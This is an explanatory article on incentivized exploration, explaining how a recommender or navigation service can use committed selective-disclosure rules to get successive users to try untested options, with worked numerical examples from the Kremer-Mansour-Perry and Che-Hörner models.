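# Inducing exploration by selective disclosure: recommendation systems, withheld information and AI safety testing

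## Why people who learn from one another explore too little

Incentivized exploration is a problem in economics and computer science. People choose one after another among options of uncertain quality, such as restaurants, driving routes or medical treatments, and each choice produces information that later choosers could use. Whoever tries a doubtful option bears any bad outcome alone, while most of the benefit of the information goes to others, so the group tries too few doubtful options. The problem is how a party that sees everyone's results, such as a review site or a navigation service, can get people to try more of these options when it can neither pay nor order them to. One answer is selective disclosure, in which that party reveals some of what it knows and withholds the rest, under a rule that everyone understands. *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry,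 2014) and *Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2018) began this line of research.

Researchers call each person who makes a choice an agent, and the party that sees the results the planner. An agent exploits when she picks what looks best from what she already knows, like a diner who goes back to the restaurant she likes. She explores when she picks an option partly to learn from it, even though she expects a worse result, as when the same diner tries the new place across the road expecting a slightly worse meal. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis write in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) that each agent would like to exploit and would like the agents before her to have explored.

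The diner's prior is her belief before she hears anything about the new place, say a 30 percent chance that it is good. If a friend praises it and she raises her estimate to 60 percent, the new figure is her posterior.

Regret is the yardstick for the group. It is the total payoff lost compared with choosing the best option every time. With T agents and two options that pay μ₁ and μ₂ on average,

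regret = T × max(μ₁, μ₂) − expected total payoff.

Suppose a visit to one bakery is worth 8 points and a visit to the other is worth 6. If 30 of 100 customers go to the worse one, each loses 2 points, so regret is 60. Researchers mostly study how regret grows with the number of customers, T. The average loss per customer stays the same if regret grows in proportion to T, but shrinks towards zero if regret grows more slowly.

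### How a group gets stuck

Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, gives the simplest example of this failure. There are two options, each with a fixed payoff that nobody knows at the start. Agents arrive one at a time, see every earlier result, and choose once. In an example from Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, option 1's payoff is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so it averages 0.5. Option 2's payoff is 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.4.

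The first agent knows only the averages and takes option 1. Suppose it pays 0.6. The second agent then chooses the certain 0.6 over option 2, a gamble worth 0.4 on average. Her choice reveals nothing new, so every later agent faces the same comparison and makes the same choice. Nobody ever tries option 2, although there was a 40 percent chance that it would have paid 1 to every one of them.

If the first payoff is above 0.4, which happens 60 percent of the time, all later agents choose option 1 too and the group never learns what option 2 pays. In 24 percent of all cases (0.6 × 0.4), the group is stuck with option 1 when option 2 would have paid 1, and the agents collect 0.7 each on average instead of 1. Only if the first payoff is below 0.4 does the second agent try option 2 and let the others find out what it pays. In every case, each agent chose correctly for herself, given all the evidence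 available.

That last point separates this failure from the better-known problem of herding, where people copy each other's choices without seeing the private information behind them. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) notes that herding comes from a blocked flow of information. In the paper's own setting, as in the example above, everyone sees all the information there is, and the group still fails because no one produces the information that is missing.

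Fixed payoffs are a simplification, and the randomness of real outcomes only sometimes leads people to try the other option. Slivkins's chapter contains a general result, which he credits to Mark Sellke, for payoffs between 0 and 1 that may vary from trial to trial. If agents see the full history, the probability that they never try option 2 is at least the gap between the two prior averages. The proof tracks the agents' estimate of how much better option 1 is. New evidence can raise or lower this estimate, but the average change is zero, so its expected value stays at the initial gap, say 0.1. Agents turn to option 2 only when the estimate has fallen to zero or below. The histories in which it stays positive to the end must therefore contribute at least 0.1 to the expected value, and since the estimate can never exceed 1, their combined probability must be at least 0.1. The bound can be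 very loose (in the example above it gives 10 percent, while the true figure is 60 percent), but it needs almost no assumptions.

How typical is this? Banihashem and colleagues prove that such failures survive when the group starts with many trials of both options, and when agents are moderately optimistic or pessimistic about options they know little about. A small share of properly optimistic agents does help a good deal, since their trials inform everybody. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, then let each agent make several decisions in a row, so that she has a reason of her own to experiment. In one special case that solves everything: if payoffs are fixed and an agent who picks twice keeps the better of her two results, the first agent tries both options and the matter is closed. With payoffs that vary and a small cost per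 trial, though, the failure comes back for any fixed number of decisions per agent, and regret again grows in proportion to the number of agents. (Agents who stay indefinitely are another matter. Each could learn the best option alone, and the trouble becomes free-riding on one another's trials.)

There are exceptions. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) works out exactly when pure exploitation succeeds in problems where one option's results carry information about another's, and it does succeed in some of them. Several groups have also found that it works well when agents differ enough in their circumstances, because a choice that is safe for one person would be an experiment for another. These results depend on strong assumptions about how payoffs relate across options and people. Where agents are alike and one option's results carry no information about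 the other's, getting stuck seems to be the normal outcome.

### Why neither silence nor openness cures it

Suppose now that a planner sees every agent's results but the agents don't see one another's. If the planner says nothing, every agent chooses option 1 based on its prior average and earns 0.5. If the planner publishes everything, the situation is the one just described, and the average payoff is 0.628 from the third agent on. An agent who knew both payoffs from the start would average 0.7. Over 1,000 agents, the group's regret is therefore 200 under silence and about 72 under full transparency. Full transparency is clearly better, but the group still loses a fixed amount per agent for as long as agents keep arriving.

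Kremer and colleagues make the same point about review sites in general. The users of such a site also generate its information, so what the site tells them affects what information it gets later. A site that gives each visitor the most accurate advice available will produce too little exploration.

The planner knows more than any one agent. An agent who cannot see the past has a reason to listen to a planner who can, and the planner can use some of that willingness to get agents to explore. Economists had already studied the limits of this kind of influence on a single listener, under the name of Bayesian persuasion.

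### The prosecutor and the judge

The standard example comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011). A judge must convict or acquit a defendant and wants to decide correctly. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially believe that the probability of guilt is 0.3. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to run (whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order), and he must by law report its full outcome. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

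Suppose 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits all 100, since each is more likely innocent than guilty. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an imperfect investigation, which returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A judge who sees "guilty" works out that the chance of guilt is exactly one half. She is then indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts, so she convicts 60 of the 100 defendants even though she knows that 70 are innocent.

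The judge is not deceived. Her posterior is 0.5 in 60 cases and 0 in 40, which averages to the prior of 0.3. Posteriors must always average to the prior, and Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only constraint, so a sender can bring about any spread of posteriors that meets it. The prosecutor uses this freedom to group 30 innocent people with the guilty. Economists call this pooling, which means sending the same message in different situations so that the listener cannot tell them apart. If the group included one more innocent person, the judge would acquit everyone in it. She gains nothing from the prosecutor's messages, since she decides 70 cases in 100 correctly, just as she would by acquitting all 100 defendants.

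The second agent in the exploration example is in much the same position, because only the planner has seen option 1's payoff. Suppose the planner recommends option 2 whenever that payoff was 0.8 or less. When she hears this recommendation, the agent infers that option 1 pays between 0 and 0.8, or 0.4 on average, which is what option 2 is worth. She is therefore indifferent, and the example again assumes that she follows the recommendation. Under full transparency, she would have tried option 2 only if option 1 had paid less than 0.4. Pooling the bad results with the middling ones therefore doubles the chance that she explores, from 40 to 80 percent.

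She is worse off under this rule than under full transparency. She averages 0.5, the same as under silence, instead of 0.58.

### Incentive compatibility and commitment

A recommendation is incentive-compatible if an agent who receives it and knows the planner's rule expects at least as high a payoff from the recommended option as from any other. If a navigation app sends one driver in twenty down an untested road, where she can expect to lose ten minutes, and saves each of the other nineteen five minutes, a driver who knows this but cannot tell which group she is in still gains 4.25 minutes on average by following the app. Slivkins shows that a planner can achieve as much by naming an option as by sending more elaborate messages, provided that agents reason correctly about the rule and trust the planner to keep to it.

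That trust is the harder part, and it depends on commitment, the planner's ability to bind itself in advance to a disclosure rule, as a school does when it announces before the exams that transcripts will show only "pass" or "fail". Suppose option 1 gives the first agent 0.95, and 998 people are still to come after the second. Under the rule above, the planner should now recommend option 1. But although trying option 2 would lower the second agent's expected reward by 0.55, it has a 40 percent chance of giving each of the 998 later agents 0.05 more, an expected gain of about 20 in total. A planner who cares about everybody will therefore want to break the rule. If the second agent expects that, she also expects to hear "option 2" almost regardless of what the first agent received, so she learns almost nothing from the recommendation and goes back to option 1.

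Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that commitment is a strong assumption but argue that it is weaker than it looks. American constitutional law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals refuse to publish randomized trials that were not registered before patients enrolled. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who can commit gains at least as much as in any other form of communication. Results that assume commitment therefore give an upper limit on what a planner whose promises are less credible can achieve.

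### What a sequence of agents adds

The prosecutor persuades only once, whereas a planner advises a series of agents. If the second agent tries option 2, the planner knows both payoffs when the third arrives and can give her valuable advice. Otherwise, it has no more to offer her than before. Each message therefore determines what the planner can learn, and what it has learned determines how much exploration it can ask of the next agent. With only two agents, the problem is close to ordinary persuasion; Kremer and colleagues locate "the real action" from the third agent onward. Their optimal policy for two options builds on this link between messages and learning. A version that Chakarov and colleagues adapt to the numbers used here gets both options tried no later than the third agent's turn.

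If agents obeyed the planner, it would face the multi-armed bandit problem, in which an algorithm picks one of several options in each round, observes only that option's payoff, and tries to maximize the total payoff. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), though the original motive was to learn from a medical trial while harming as few patients as possible. The problem is trivial in the running example if agents obey, because the planner can have the first agent try option 1 and the second try option 2, then send everyone else to whichever option paid more. Total regret is 0.5, however many agents come.

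When payoffs vary, a couple of trials can't reliably show which option is best. This is the bandit problem, which has a large literature. Good bandit algorithms keep regret growing roughly with the square root of the number of rounds even in the worst case, so a hundred times as many agents means about ten times the regret. Under pure exploitation, regret often grows a hundredfold. But an algorithm on a website can only recommend options, not choose them. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2026) points out that people who use the system briefly have no stake in its long-run learning and may ignore its advice, even though their actions are its only source of data. Incentivized exploration adds to the bandit problem the condition that every recommendation be worth following.

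### The kinds of evidence

Most of what researchers know about this comes from theorems about agents who know the planner's rule, share its prior and update their beliefs correctly. Slivkins lists ways people might not fit these assumptions, such as disliking being singled out for an experiment or resisting a recommendation that comes with no supporting evidence. Laboratory experiments can test this directly, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can tell the subjects the rule. Field experiments give up some of that control to observe real choices. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on MovieLens, a film recommendation site.

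Kremer and colleagues report that the president and co-founder of Waze, the navigation company, admitted that it sometimes recommends a route because it has no information about that route, then uses the driver's experience to serve later drivers. This is good evidence that a large platform has explored on its users, but much weaker evidence for the theory, because drivers who did not know of the practice could hardly have considered it before following the directions. TripAdvisor, the travel review site and the paper's other main example, keeps its ranking formula secret.

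## What theory shows for two options with fixed payoffs

Kremer and colleagues study the setting of the running example. Two options have fixed payoffs, R₁ and R₂, that nobody knows at the start, and only the planner sees the results. Everyone knows how likely each possible payoff is, and option 1's expected payoff is at least as high as option 2's (μ₁ ≥ μ₂). The payoffs are independent, so trying one option reveals nothing about the other.

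Each of the T agents knows her place in line, chooses once and leaves, so she cannot wait for somebody else to go first. The planner wants to maximize the agents' average payoff. It commits to a rule that fixes what it will tell each agent after every possible history, and the agents know this rule.

### Why a bare recommendation is enough

The planner loses nothing by just naming an option instead of sending star ratings or partial histories. Under any more elaborate rule, there is a set of messages after which agent 5, say, would choose option 2. The planner can replace all of these messages with "take option 2". If option 2 was at least as good for her after each original message, it is at least as good on average over all of them, so she still takes it. The same replacement works for option 1 and for every other agent, so everyone chooses as before. Economists call this the revelation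 principle.

The planner has to recommend option 1 to the first agent, because she knows that it has learned nothing yet. Once the planner has seen both payoffs, it should recommend the better option to all later agents, since this raises their payoffs and gives them more reason to follow the recommendation. The only remaining choice is who tries option 2 first. A policy therefore divides option 1's possible payoffs among the agents. If R₁ falls in agent 4's share, for example, agent 4 is the first to try option 2.

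An agent who hears "option 2" cannot tell why. Perhaps somebody has already tried it and it turned out better than option 1, in which case she gains by following. Or perhaps she is the first to try it, in which case she usually expects to lose. She follows the recommendation if

(chance that the planner already knows option 2 is better) × (average of R₂ − R₁ in those cases)

is at least as large as

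(chance that she is the first to try option 2) × (average of R₁ − μ₂ in those cases).

The planner only needs to check that option 2 is worth taking when the planner recommends it. Option 1 is at least as good on average, so if that condition holds, option 1 must be worth taking when the planner recommends option 1.

### A worked example

In Kremer and colleagues' example, R₁ is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 5, with an average of 2, and R₂ anything from −5 to 5, with an average of 0. If there are 600 separate queues of agents, with option 1's payoff spread evenly over its range, each one-point stretch of R₁ contains 100 queues.

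If the planner publishes everything, agent 2 tries option 2 only when R₁ is 0 or less, which happens in 100 of the 600 queues. In the other 500, nobody ever tries option 2.

Suppose instead that the planner recommends option 2 to agent 2 whenever R₁ is 1 or less. She hears this in 200 queues, and in those queues option 1 pays 0 on average, exactly what she expects from option 2. She is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then follows the recommendation. (A planner that doubts this can lower the threshold by a hair, as Chakarov and colleagues do in their own example, where they use 0.799 instead of 0.8.)

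When agent 3 arrives, the planner knows both payoffs in those 200 queues. Option 2 turned out better in 100 of them, by 2.53 points on average, so sending agent 3 to option 2 in these queues gains her 253 points. The planner can then also send her to an untested option 2 in other queues, and she has no reason to disobey as long as her expected losses there total at most 253 points. An untested option 2 is worth 0 on average, so her expected loss from trying it equals option 1's payoff. This loss is smallest in the queues where option 1 pays just above 1. If the planner explores all queues where option 1 pays between 1 and some threshold c, it adds 100 × (c − 1) queues with an average loss of (c + 1)/2, for a total of 50 × (c² − 1). This equals 253 when c is 2.46.

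The later thresholds follow in the same way. When option 1 pays r, option 2 beats it with probability (5 − r)/10 and by (5 − r)/2 on average. Adding this up over all the tested queues gives a rule for getting from one agent's threshold c to the next agent's threshold c′:

c′² = c² + [216 − (5 − c)³] / 30.

| Agent | Points gained from option 2 where the planner has already tested it | Tries option 2 first when R₁ is | Queues in which she is first |
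|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 or less | 200 |
| 3 | 253 | 1 to 2.46 | 146 |
| 4 | 333 | 2.46 to 3.57 | 110 |
| 5 | 355 | 3.57 to 4.45 | 89 |
| 6 | 360 | 4.45 to 5 | 55 |

Agent 6 completes the last 55 queues and loses only 259 points on them, which is below the limit. From the seventh agent on, everyone gets the better option.

Kremer and colleagues print different numbers. They give agent 3 a threshold of 3.23 and have agent 4 finish, which violates their own constraint. Their appendix correctly calculates an average gain of 2.53 when R₁ is at most 1 and R₂ exceeds R₁. But they then weight this gain by the chance that R₁ is at most 1, leaving out the condition that R₂ exceeds R₁. This is like counting 200 queues when there are only 100, and it doubles agent 3's gain to 507 points. Their equation as printed gives a threshold of 3.34, so 3.23 appears to be a second, smaller error. With a threshold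 of 3.23, an agent 3 who followed the advice to take option 2 would lose 0.68 points on average, so she would refuse. Chakarov and colleagues include the missing condition when they do the same calculation for their example. Kremer and colleagues had the same figures in their working paper of May 2013. The figures are only an illustration, and none of the theorems depend on them.

### Why the thresholds rise

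The planner in the example starts with the lowest payoffs of option 1 and works upwards. If it used agent 3's 253 points at the top of the range instead, it could have her explore when R₁ is between 4.46 and 5, which covers 54 queues rather than 146. The information would be nearly worthless, because option 2 can hardly beat an option that pays 4.7. Over all 600 queues, each later agent would gain a total of about a quarter of a point, compared with 79 points if agent 3 explores when R₁ is between 1 and 2.46.

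Kremer and colleagues turn this into a general proof with an operation they call a swap. Suppose a policy has an early agent explore after high payoffs of option 1 and a later agent explore after lower ones. The swap exchanges some of the early agent's high payoffs for some of the later agent's low ones, in amounts that keep the early agent's expected loss the same. An agent loses less by exploring after a low payoff, so the early agent now explores in more cases for the same expected loss. The agents between the two do better because the planner has tested option 2 in more cases, and in cases where option 1 is easier to beat. The later agent does at least as well for the same reason. The swap thus raises the total payoff without weakening any agent's reason to follow the advice, so the best policy must have agents explore after low payoffs first and high ones later.

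The planner should also have each agent explore as much as she will accept before leaving any exploration to the next. If agent 3 would agree to explore in a case assigned to agent 4, reassigning that case to agent 3 lets agent 4 get the better of two known options instead of having to try the unknown one herself. Together these arguments imply that the optimal policy is a rising series of thresholds on R₁, each as high as the agent's incentive allows.

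### How many agents explore, and what it costs

Each new test increases the gain the planner can use to persuade the next agent to explore. In the example, this gain rises from 253 points to 333, 355 and 360, so every agent after the third can take on at least as much expected loss as the third does. The total loss to be shared among the agents after the second is fixed at μ₁ − μ₂, or 2 points, per queue, which makes 1,200 points over the 600 queues. Dividing 1,200 by 253 gives 4.74, so at most four of these agents can explore to their limit before a fifth takes the remainder. The last explorer is therefore agent 7 at the latest.

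Kremer and colleagues give the general bound as (μ₁ − μ₂)/α, where α is agent 3's expected gain from the cases that agent 2 has tested. They apply it to the last explorer's place in line, which cannot be right, because the bound in the example is 4.74 and the last explorer is sixth. Their proof adds up the losses from the third agent onwards, so the count must start with that agent. This shifts the limit by a few places but does not change the main conclusion that the number of explorers does not depend on how many agents come.

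Total regret therefore stops growing after agent 6. In the example, an agent who always got the better option would average 2.6. Under the policy, agents 1 to 5 average 2, agent 6 averages 2.17, and everyone after that averages 2.6. Total regret stays at 3.4 points however many more agents arrive, so the average loss per agent shrinks in proportion to 1/T. It is 0.034 for 100 agents and 0.0034 for 1,000. Under full transparency, each agent from the third on loses an average of 0.35, so the planner's policy has lower total regret once there are at least nine agents.

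A planner who could give orders would achieve what economists call the first-best. With a long queue, such a planner would have agent 2 try option 2 whatever option 1 had paid, and total regret would be 3.2. Under the policy, which has to persuade people instead, total regret is only 0.23 points higher over the entire queue. Persuasion takes longer, but the delay occurs mainly when option 1 is already good and there is little to gain from knowing about option 2.

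Some early agents do worse under this policy than they would under full transparency. Agents 3 to 5 average 2, compared with 2.25 under transparency. They would also get 2 by ignoring the planner and taking option 1, because the planner has them explore so much that the expected loss cancels everything they gain from its knowledge. Agent 6 would also do slightly better under transparency. An agent who knew she was one of the first six would prefer a site that published everything.

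### When few agents remain

With a short queue, exploring after a high payoff isn't worth the cost even if an agent would agree to it. The planner compares the explorer's expected loss with the gain to the people behind her. For agent t, the highest payoff of option 1 at which exploration still pays is the value vₜ that solves

(T − t) × E[max(R₂ − vₜ, 0)] = vₜ − μ₂.

This cut-off falls with t because fewer people are left to benefit, although Kremer and colleagues write that it increases. With ten agents in the example, it is 2.5 for agent 2 and 2.39 for agent 3. Agent 3 would accept exploration up to 2.46, but the planner stops at 2.39, so nobody explores above that. With 1,000 agents, the cut-off matters only for agent 6, who explores up to 4.69 instead of 5. In the 5 percent of cases above 4.69, nobody tries option 2. The planner gives up the chance of a slightly better option because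 the expected loss from trying it outweighs the expected benefit.

### When the method fails

Exploration starts with agent 2, who agrees to explore only because option 1 might have paid less than option 2's average. Suppose it couldn't have, for instance because R₁ lies between 0 and 5 while option 2 still averages 0. Then agent 2 knows that option 1 is the better choice whatever agent 1 received, and no message can persuade her to try option 2. Agent 3 can work this out, so she knows that the planner has learned nothing about option 2. She also takes option 1, as does everyone after her. Kremer and colleagues conclude that no disclosure policy can produce any exploration in this case.

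The method still works when a bad first result is unlikely, as long as it is possible. If R₁ ranges from −0.1 to 5, it falls below option 2's average only 2 percent of the time, so the planner can start testing option 2 in only a small share of cases. But each test makes the next agent easier to persuade, and the same calculation as before shows that the tenth agent completes the testing, compared with the sixth in the original example. The general bound of about 50 agents is very loose here.

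Slivkins extends the condition to options whose payoffs are related and may vary from trial to trial. Exploration is possible if and only if some number of trials of option 1 could lead people to believe that option 2 is better. Even very poor results for option 1 may not do this. If people think option 1 is better than option 2 by the same amount however well option 1 does, a terrible result for option 1 lowers their opinion of both equally, and they still prefer option 1.

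The payoffs need not vary smoothly, either. *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Cohen and Mansour, 2018) studies payoffs that take only a few values, where a threshold alone may not divide the cases finely enough. Suppose option 1 pays −1 with probability 0.2, 0 with probability 0.4 and 1 with probability 0.4, while option 2 pays 1 with probability 0.25 and −1 otherwise, an average of −0.5. Agent 2 expects to gain 0.5 from choosing option 2 if option 1 paid −1, and to lose 0.5 if it paid 0. If the planner recommended option 2 in both cases, she would refuse, because a payoff of 0 is twice as likely as −1. The planner can instead toss a coin, so that when option 1 has paid 0, agent 2 explores on heads and agent 3 on tails. Both will then follow the recommendation. In the paper, the planner makes one random draw at the start to decide who will explore if exploration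 is needed.

### Not knowing one's place in line

So far every agent has known exactly how many people came before her. A driver who opens a navigation app is unlikely to know this, but she does know whether it is before, during or after rush hour. Kremer and colleagues therefore also consider agents who know only which block of the queue they are in and think every place in that block equally likely.

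The optimal policy still uses rising thresholds, but now only the first agent in each block explores. The policy recommends option 2 to the others in the block only if it is known to be better. An agent who is told to take option 2 cannot tell whether she is the explorer, so the chance that it is already known to be better helps persuade her to take it.

Suppose in the example that agents 2 to 6 know only that they are among those five. The planner can then have agent 2 try option 2 in all 600 queues, which would otherwise take five agents in turn. The second agents lose 1,200 points in total, while agents 3, 4, 5 and 6 gain 360 points each, or 1,440 together. Someone in this block who hears "option 2" therefore gains on average by following the recommendation, even though one of the five is certain to be the one who explores. A block of four would be too small, because the gains would total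 only 1,080 points.

Kremer and colleagues prove that merging neighbouring blocks always makes the outcome more efficient. If nobody knows anything about her place, the planner can achieve the first-best. Each agent then sees herself as equally likely to be anywhere in the queue, so what she expects from following the rule is the average payoff of all the agents. This is exactly what the planner maximizes, and the conflict between them disappears. (*Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* treats uncertainty about arrival as a mild assumption, since people need only be unsure how many others used the system before them.)

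It also gives people a reason to find out their place in the order. If agent 2 learned hers, she would turn down a recommendation that is worth 0 to her on average when option 1 is worth 2. Kremer and colleagues suggest that if agents would spend time or money to learn their place, the planner may do better with the slower policy, which works even when everyone knows her place.

### Adding money

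Kremer and colleagues argue that a planner with a budget to pay people to explore should spend it all on the second agent and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. A point of expected payment offsets a point of expected loss for any agent, but what agent 2 learns helps every later agent and makes each of them easier to persuade. In the example, an expected payment of half a point per queue raises agent 2's threshold from 1 to 2.65, and 2 points would get her to explore in every case. They add that the advice holds even if the money has to come from taxes that do some economic damage.

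It is less clear that the planner should want to pay. Paying agent 2 two points would save only the 0.23 points lost by using persuasion instead of orders. The payment is a transfer rather than a loss, but a fairly small loss from raising the funds would wipe out the benefit. *Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014) studies a planner that pays agents to explore, and gives the example of agencies that fund scientists to do risky research.

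### When payoffs vary from trial to trial

When payoffs vary between 0 and 1, a single trial is weak evidence of an option's average payoff, so Kremer and colleagues keep the thresholds but replace single agents with large groups. Everyone in a group gets the same recommendation. The first group takes option 1, and the planner uses the group's average payoff much as it used R₁ before. Each later group has its own range, and the group whose range contains that average tries option 2. The planner then recommends the option with the higher average to all remaining groups.

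Kremer and colleagues set the group size at T^(2/3) × ln T, which makes the averages accurate to within about T^(−1/3) with very high probability. As before, exploration ends after a fixed number of groups. The average loss per agent is at most a constant times ln T / T^(1/3), which still shrinks towards zero, but far more slowly than the 1/T of the fixed-payoff case. Ignoring the logarithm, multiplying the number of agents by 100 multiplies total regret by about 22, compared with 10 for a good bandit algorithm.

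The guarantee is of little use unless the number of agents is very large. With a million agents, each group has about 138,000 members, so the whole queue holds only about seven groups. A problem that needed six stages, as the worked example does, could use up most of the queue before the planner finished. This is partly because the planner fixes the group size in advance and never updates its estimate of option 1 after the first group. Slivkins notes that exploring on a schedule that ignores the results can do no better than this rate, even when agents obey. Mansour and colleagues later designed incentive-compatible policies that adapt to the results and match the growth rate of the best bandit algorithms.

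## What theory shows when good news about a product arrives gradually

In Kremer and colleagues' basic model, a single trial reveals everything about an option. Feedback on a new film or song is usually slower, because few users rate it and tastes differ. Che and Hörner built their model around this delay. The planner has one product, which is either good or bad, and agents choose whether to use it. At some point the planner may receive good news, which in this model is conclusive proof that the product is good. The more people use a good product, the sooner the news tends to arrive, while a bad product never produces any.

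Once the planner has good news about a product, it recommends the product to everyone. Deciding what to do before then is harder. Che and Hörner use the word "spam" for a recommendation of a product that the planner has not yet found to be good. Agents may not want to follow spam if they recognize it, so the planner has to mix it with genuine recommendations.

### A film with two audiences

Che and Hörner start with a film that has one audience at time 1 and another at time 2. A good film is worth 1 to each viewer and a bad one 0. Suppose the prior probability that the film is good is 0.45, and each viewer could instead spend the evening on something worth 0.5. Nobody would then watch without further information. Before the first audience arrives, the planner does its own research, which identifies a good film with probability 0.2.

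Out of 1,000 such films, 450 are good, and the research identifies 90 of them. The planner has no news about the other 910, of which 360 are good and 550 bad. Suppose it recommends the 90 to everyone and each of the 910 to a randomly chosen fraction α of the first audience. A viewer who hears a recommendation then believes that the film is good with probability

(90 + 360α) / (90 + 910α).

If α is 1, she hears a recommendation for every film, learns nothing and stays at home. If α is close to 0, she can be almost sure that a recommendation is genuine. Her belief that a recommended film is good equals the cost of 0.5 when α is 9/19, or about 47 percent. At that level she hears 521 recommendations, half of them for good films, and just breaks even by following them.

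When a fraction α of the first audience watches a good film, the planner receives good news about it with probability α. The planner therefore learns of about 171 more good films, and the second audience benefits because the planner can recommend 261 films to it instead of 90. The planner has no reason to add unwarranted recommendations at this stage, because no later audience would benefit from what it learned.

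Under full transparency, each audience gains an average of 0.045 per film, because 90 films in 1,000 each yield a gain of 0.5. The planner multiplies the second audience's gain by a discount factor of 0.9, so total welfare is 0.0855. With unwarranted recommendations at the 47 percent limit, the first audience gains nothing and the second gains 0.130. After discounting, total welfare is 0.117, which is 37 percent higher than under full transparency, although the first audience is worse off. A planner who could order everybody to watch would reach 0.1525.

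With these numbers, unwarranted recommendations raise welfare if the prior is at least 0.397. Below that, too many films are bad, so the planner should recommend only those it knows to be good.

### News that arrives over time

In the full model, agents arrive continuously after the launch, and each of them chooses once. If the product is good, news arrives at the rate

λ(ρ + α),

where α is now the fraction of current agents who follow an unwarranted recommendation and λ sets how quickly use turns into news. The remaining term, ρ, is background learning, the information that the planner gets without inducing anyone to explore. It may come from the planner's own research or from fans who would use the product anyway. Che and Hörner do not ask why users report their experiences and simply assume that news arrives at this rate.

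While no news comes, the planner becomes more pessimistic. Its belief p that the product is good starts at the prior p₀ and falls according to

dp/dt = −λ(ρ + α) p (1 − p).

The more the planner could have learned by now, the more the absence of news counts against the product.

Agents don't see whether news has arrived, but they know the rule and the launch date, so they can work out how likely it is. An agent follows a recommendation only if it leaves her belief at or above the cost c. When the prior is below the cost, this puts a cap on unwarranted recommendations:

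α ≤ (1 − c)(p₀ − p) / [(1 − p₀)(c − p)].

Che and Hörner illustrate the policy with a cost of 2/3, background learning of 1/4, a prior of 1/2, a discount rate of 1/10 and a news rate λ of 4/5. If time is measured in years, a good product that everyone used would produce news once a year on average, with background learning accounting for a fifth of that rate.

With 600 such products, 300 of them good, news has confirmed 100 good ones by the time the planner's belief about the rest has fallen to 0.40. Of the 500 without news, 200 are good. The cap at this point is 25 percent, so the planner recommends to an agent the 100 confirmed products and 125 of the others, of which 50 are good. Good products therefore make up 150 of her 225 recommendations, or two-thirds, which equals the cost of using a product. She breaks even because her gain of 1/3 on each of the 100 confirmed products offsets her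 average loss of 4/15 on each of the 125 others.

| Planner's belief without news | Years since launch | Chance that news has arrived by then | Cap on unwarranted recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.77 | 9% | 15% |
| 0.40 | 1.33 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.353 | 1.80 | 23% | 31% |

### Why exploration starts small, grows and then stops

At launch, the planner has had no time to receive news, so any recommendation must be unwarranted, and agents whose prior is below the cost ignore it. As time passes, news is more likely to have arrived, so agents are readier to believe that the planner has received it, even when it hasn't. Following an unwarranted recommendation also becomes worse for the agent, because the planner's belief that the product is good falls while no news arrives. But the agents' growing trust outweighs this, so the cap keeps rising.

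In the example the planner stops when its belief reaches 0.353, although agents would still follow its advice. One more agent who explores loses c − p on average. The benefit to later agents is

λ p v / (1 + λρ/r),

where r is the discount rate and v = (1 − c)/r is the value, from then on, of knowing that the product is good. The denominator reflects the fact that background learning might have brought the same news later anyway. In the example it equals 3, so two-thirds of the benefit disappears. Cost and benefit are both 0.314 at a belief of 0.353, and below that the cost is greater.

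A planner who could give orders would stop exploring at the same belief. After stopping, both planners rely on background learning alone, so a little more exploration just before that point is worth the same to both.

A planner who could give orders would have everyone explore from the first day and would reach 0.353 in about seven months, while a planner who has to persuade takes 1.8 years. (Che and Hörner (2015), in *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, give about 2.4 years, which does not match their formulas.) Both planners have learned the same amount when they stop, but the persuading planner gets more of it from background learning over the longer period, and agents explore only about half as much in total.

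Until exploration stops, agents gain nothing on average and would do better under full transparency, much like the early agents in Kremer and colleagues' model. In that model the average loss shrinks to zero as the queue grows, but Che and Hörner find that the loss in theirs does not vanish, because the planner has to wait for its recommendations to become credible.

All this applies when the prior is below the cost. If the prior were 0.7 and the cost 2/3, agents would use the product without any advice, and the planner could recommend it to everyone until its own belief fell to 0.353. Agents would learn nothing from this recommendation, so their belief would stay at 0.7 and they would follow it, and the planner would achieve the first-best. Under full transparency, exploration would end much earlier, once the published belief fell below 2/3.

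If bad news about a product arrives faster than good news, the planner's belief that the product is good rises as time passes without bad news. In Che and Hörner's example, the prior is 2/7 and the cost is 1/2, and even a planner who could order people to explore would wait until its belief had risen to 0.339. A planner who has to persuade people starts later still, because it gets less exploration once it starts.

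### What background learning contributes

If ρ is zero and the prior is below the cost, the planner can't get anyone to explore. The cap is zero at launch, so nobody uses the product and no news can arrive. The planner's belief stays at the prior, which keeps the cap at zero. Agents understand this, so they know that no later recommendation can be based on news.

A little background learning is enough to start the process. The possibility of news from research makes a few unwarranted recommendations credible. The people who follow them may produce news of their own, which makes further recommendations credible. In the example, doubling background learning from 0.25 to 0.5 shortens the time until the cap reaches 15 percent from about nine months to about five. A planner who could give orders would reach the same belief in about two months in either case. The extra research would save the planner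 only about 12 days, because orders don't need to be credible and the planner gains only the direct benefit of the research.

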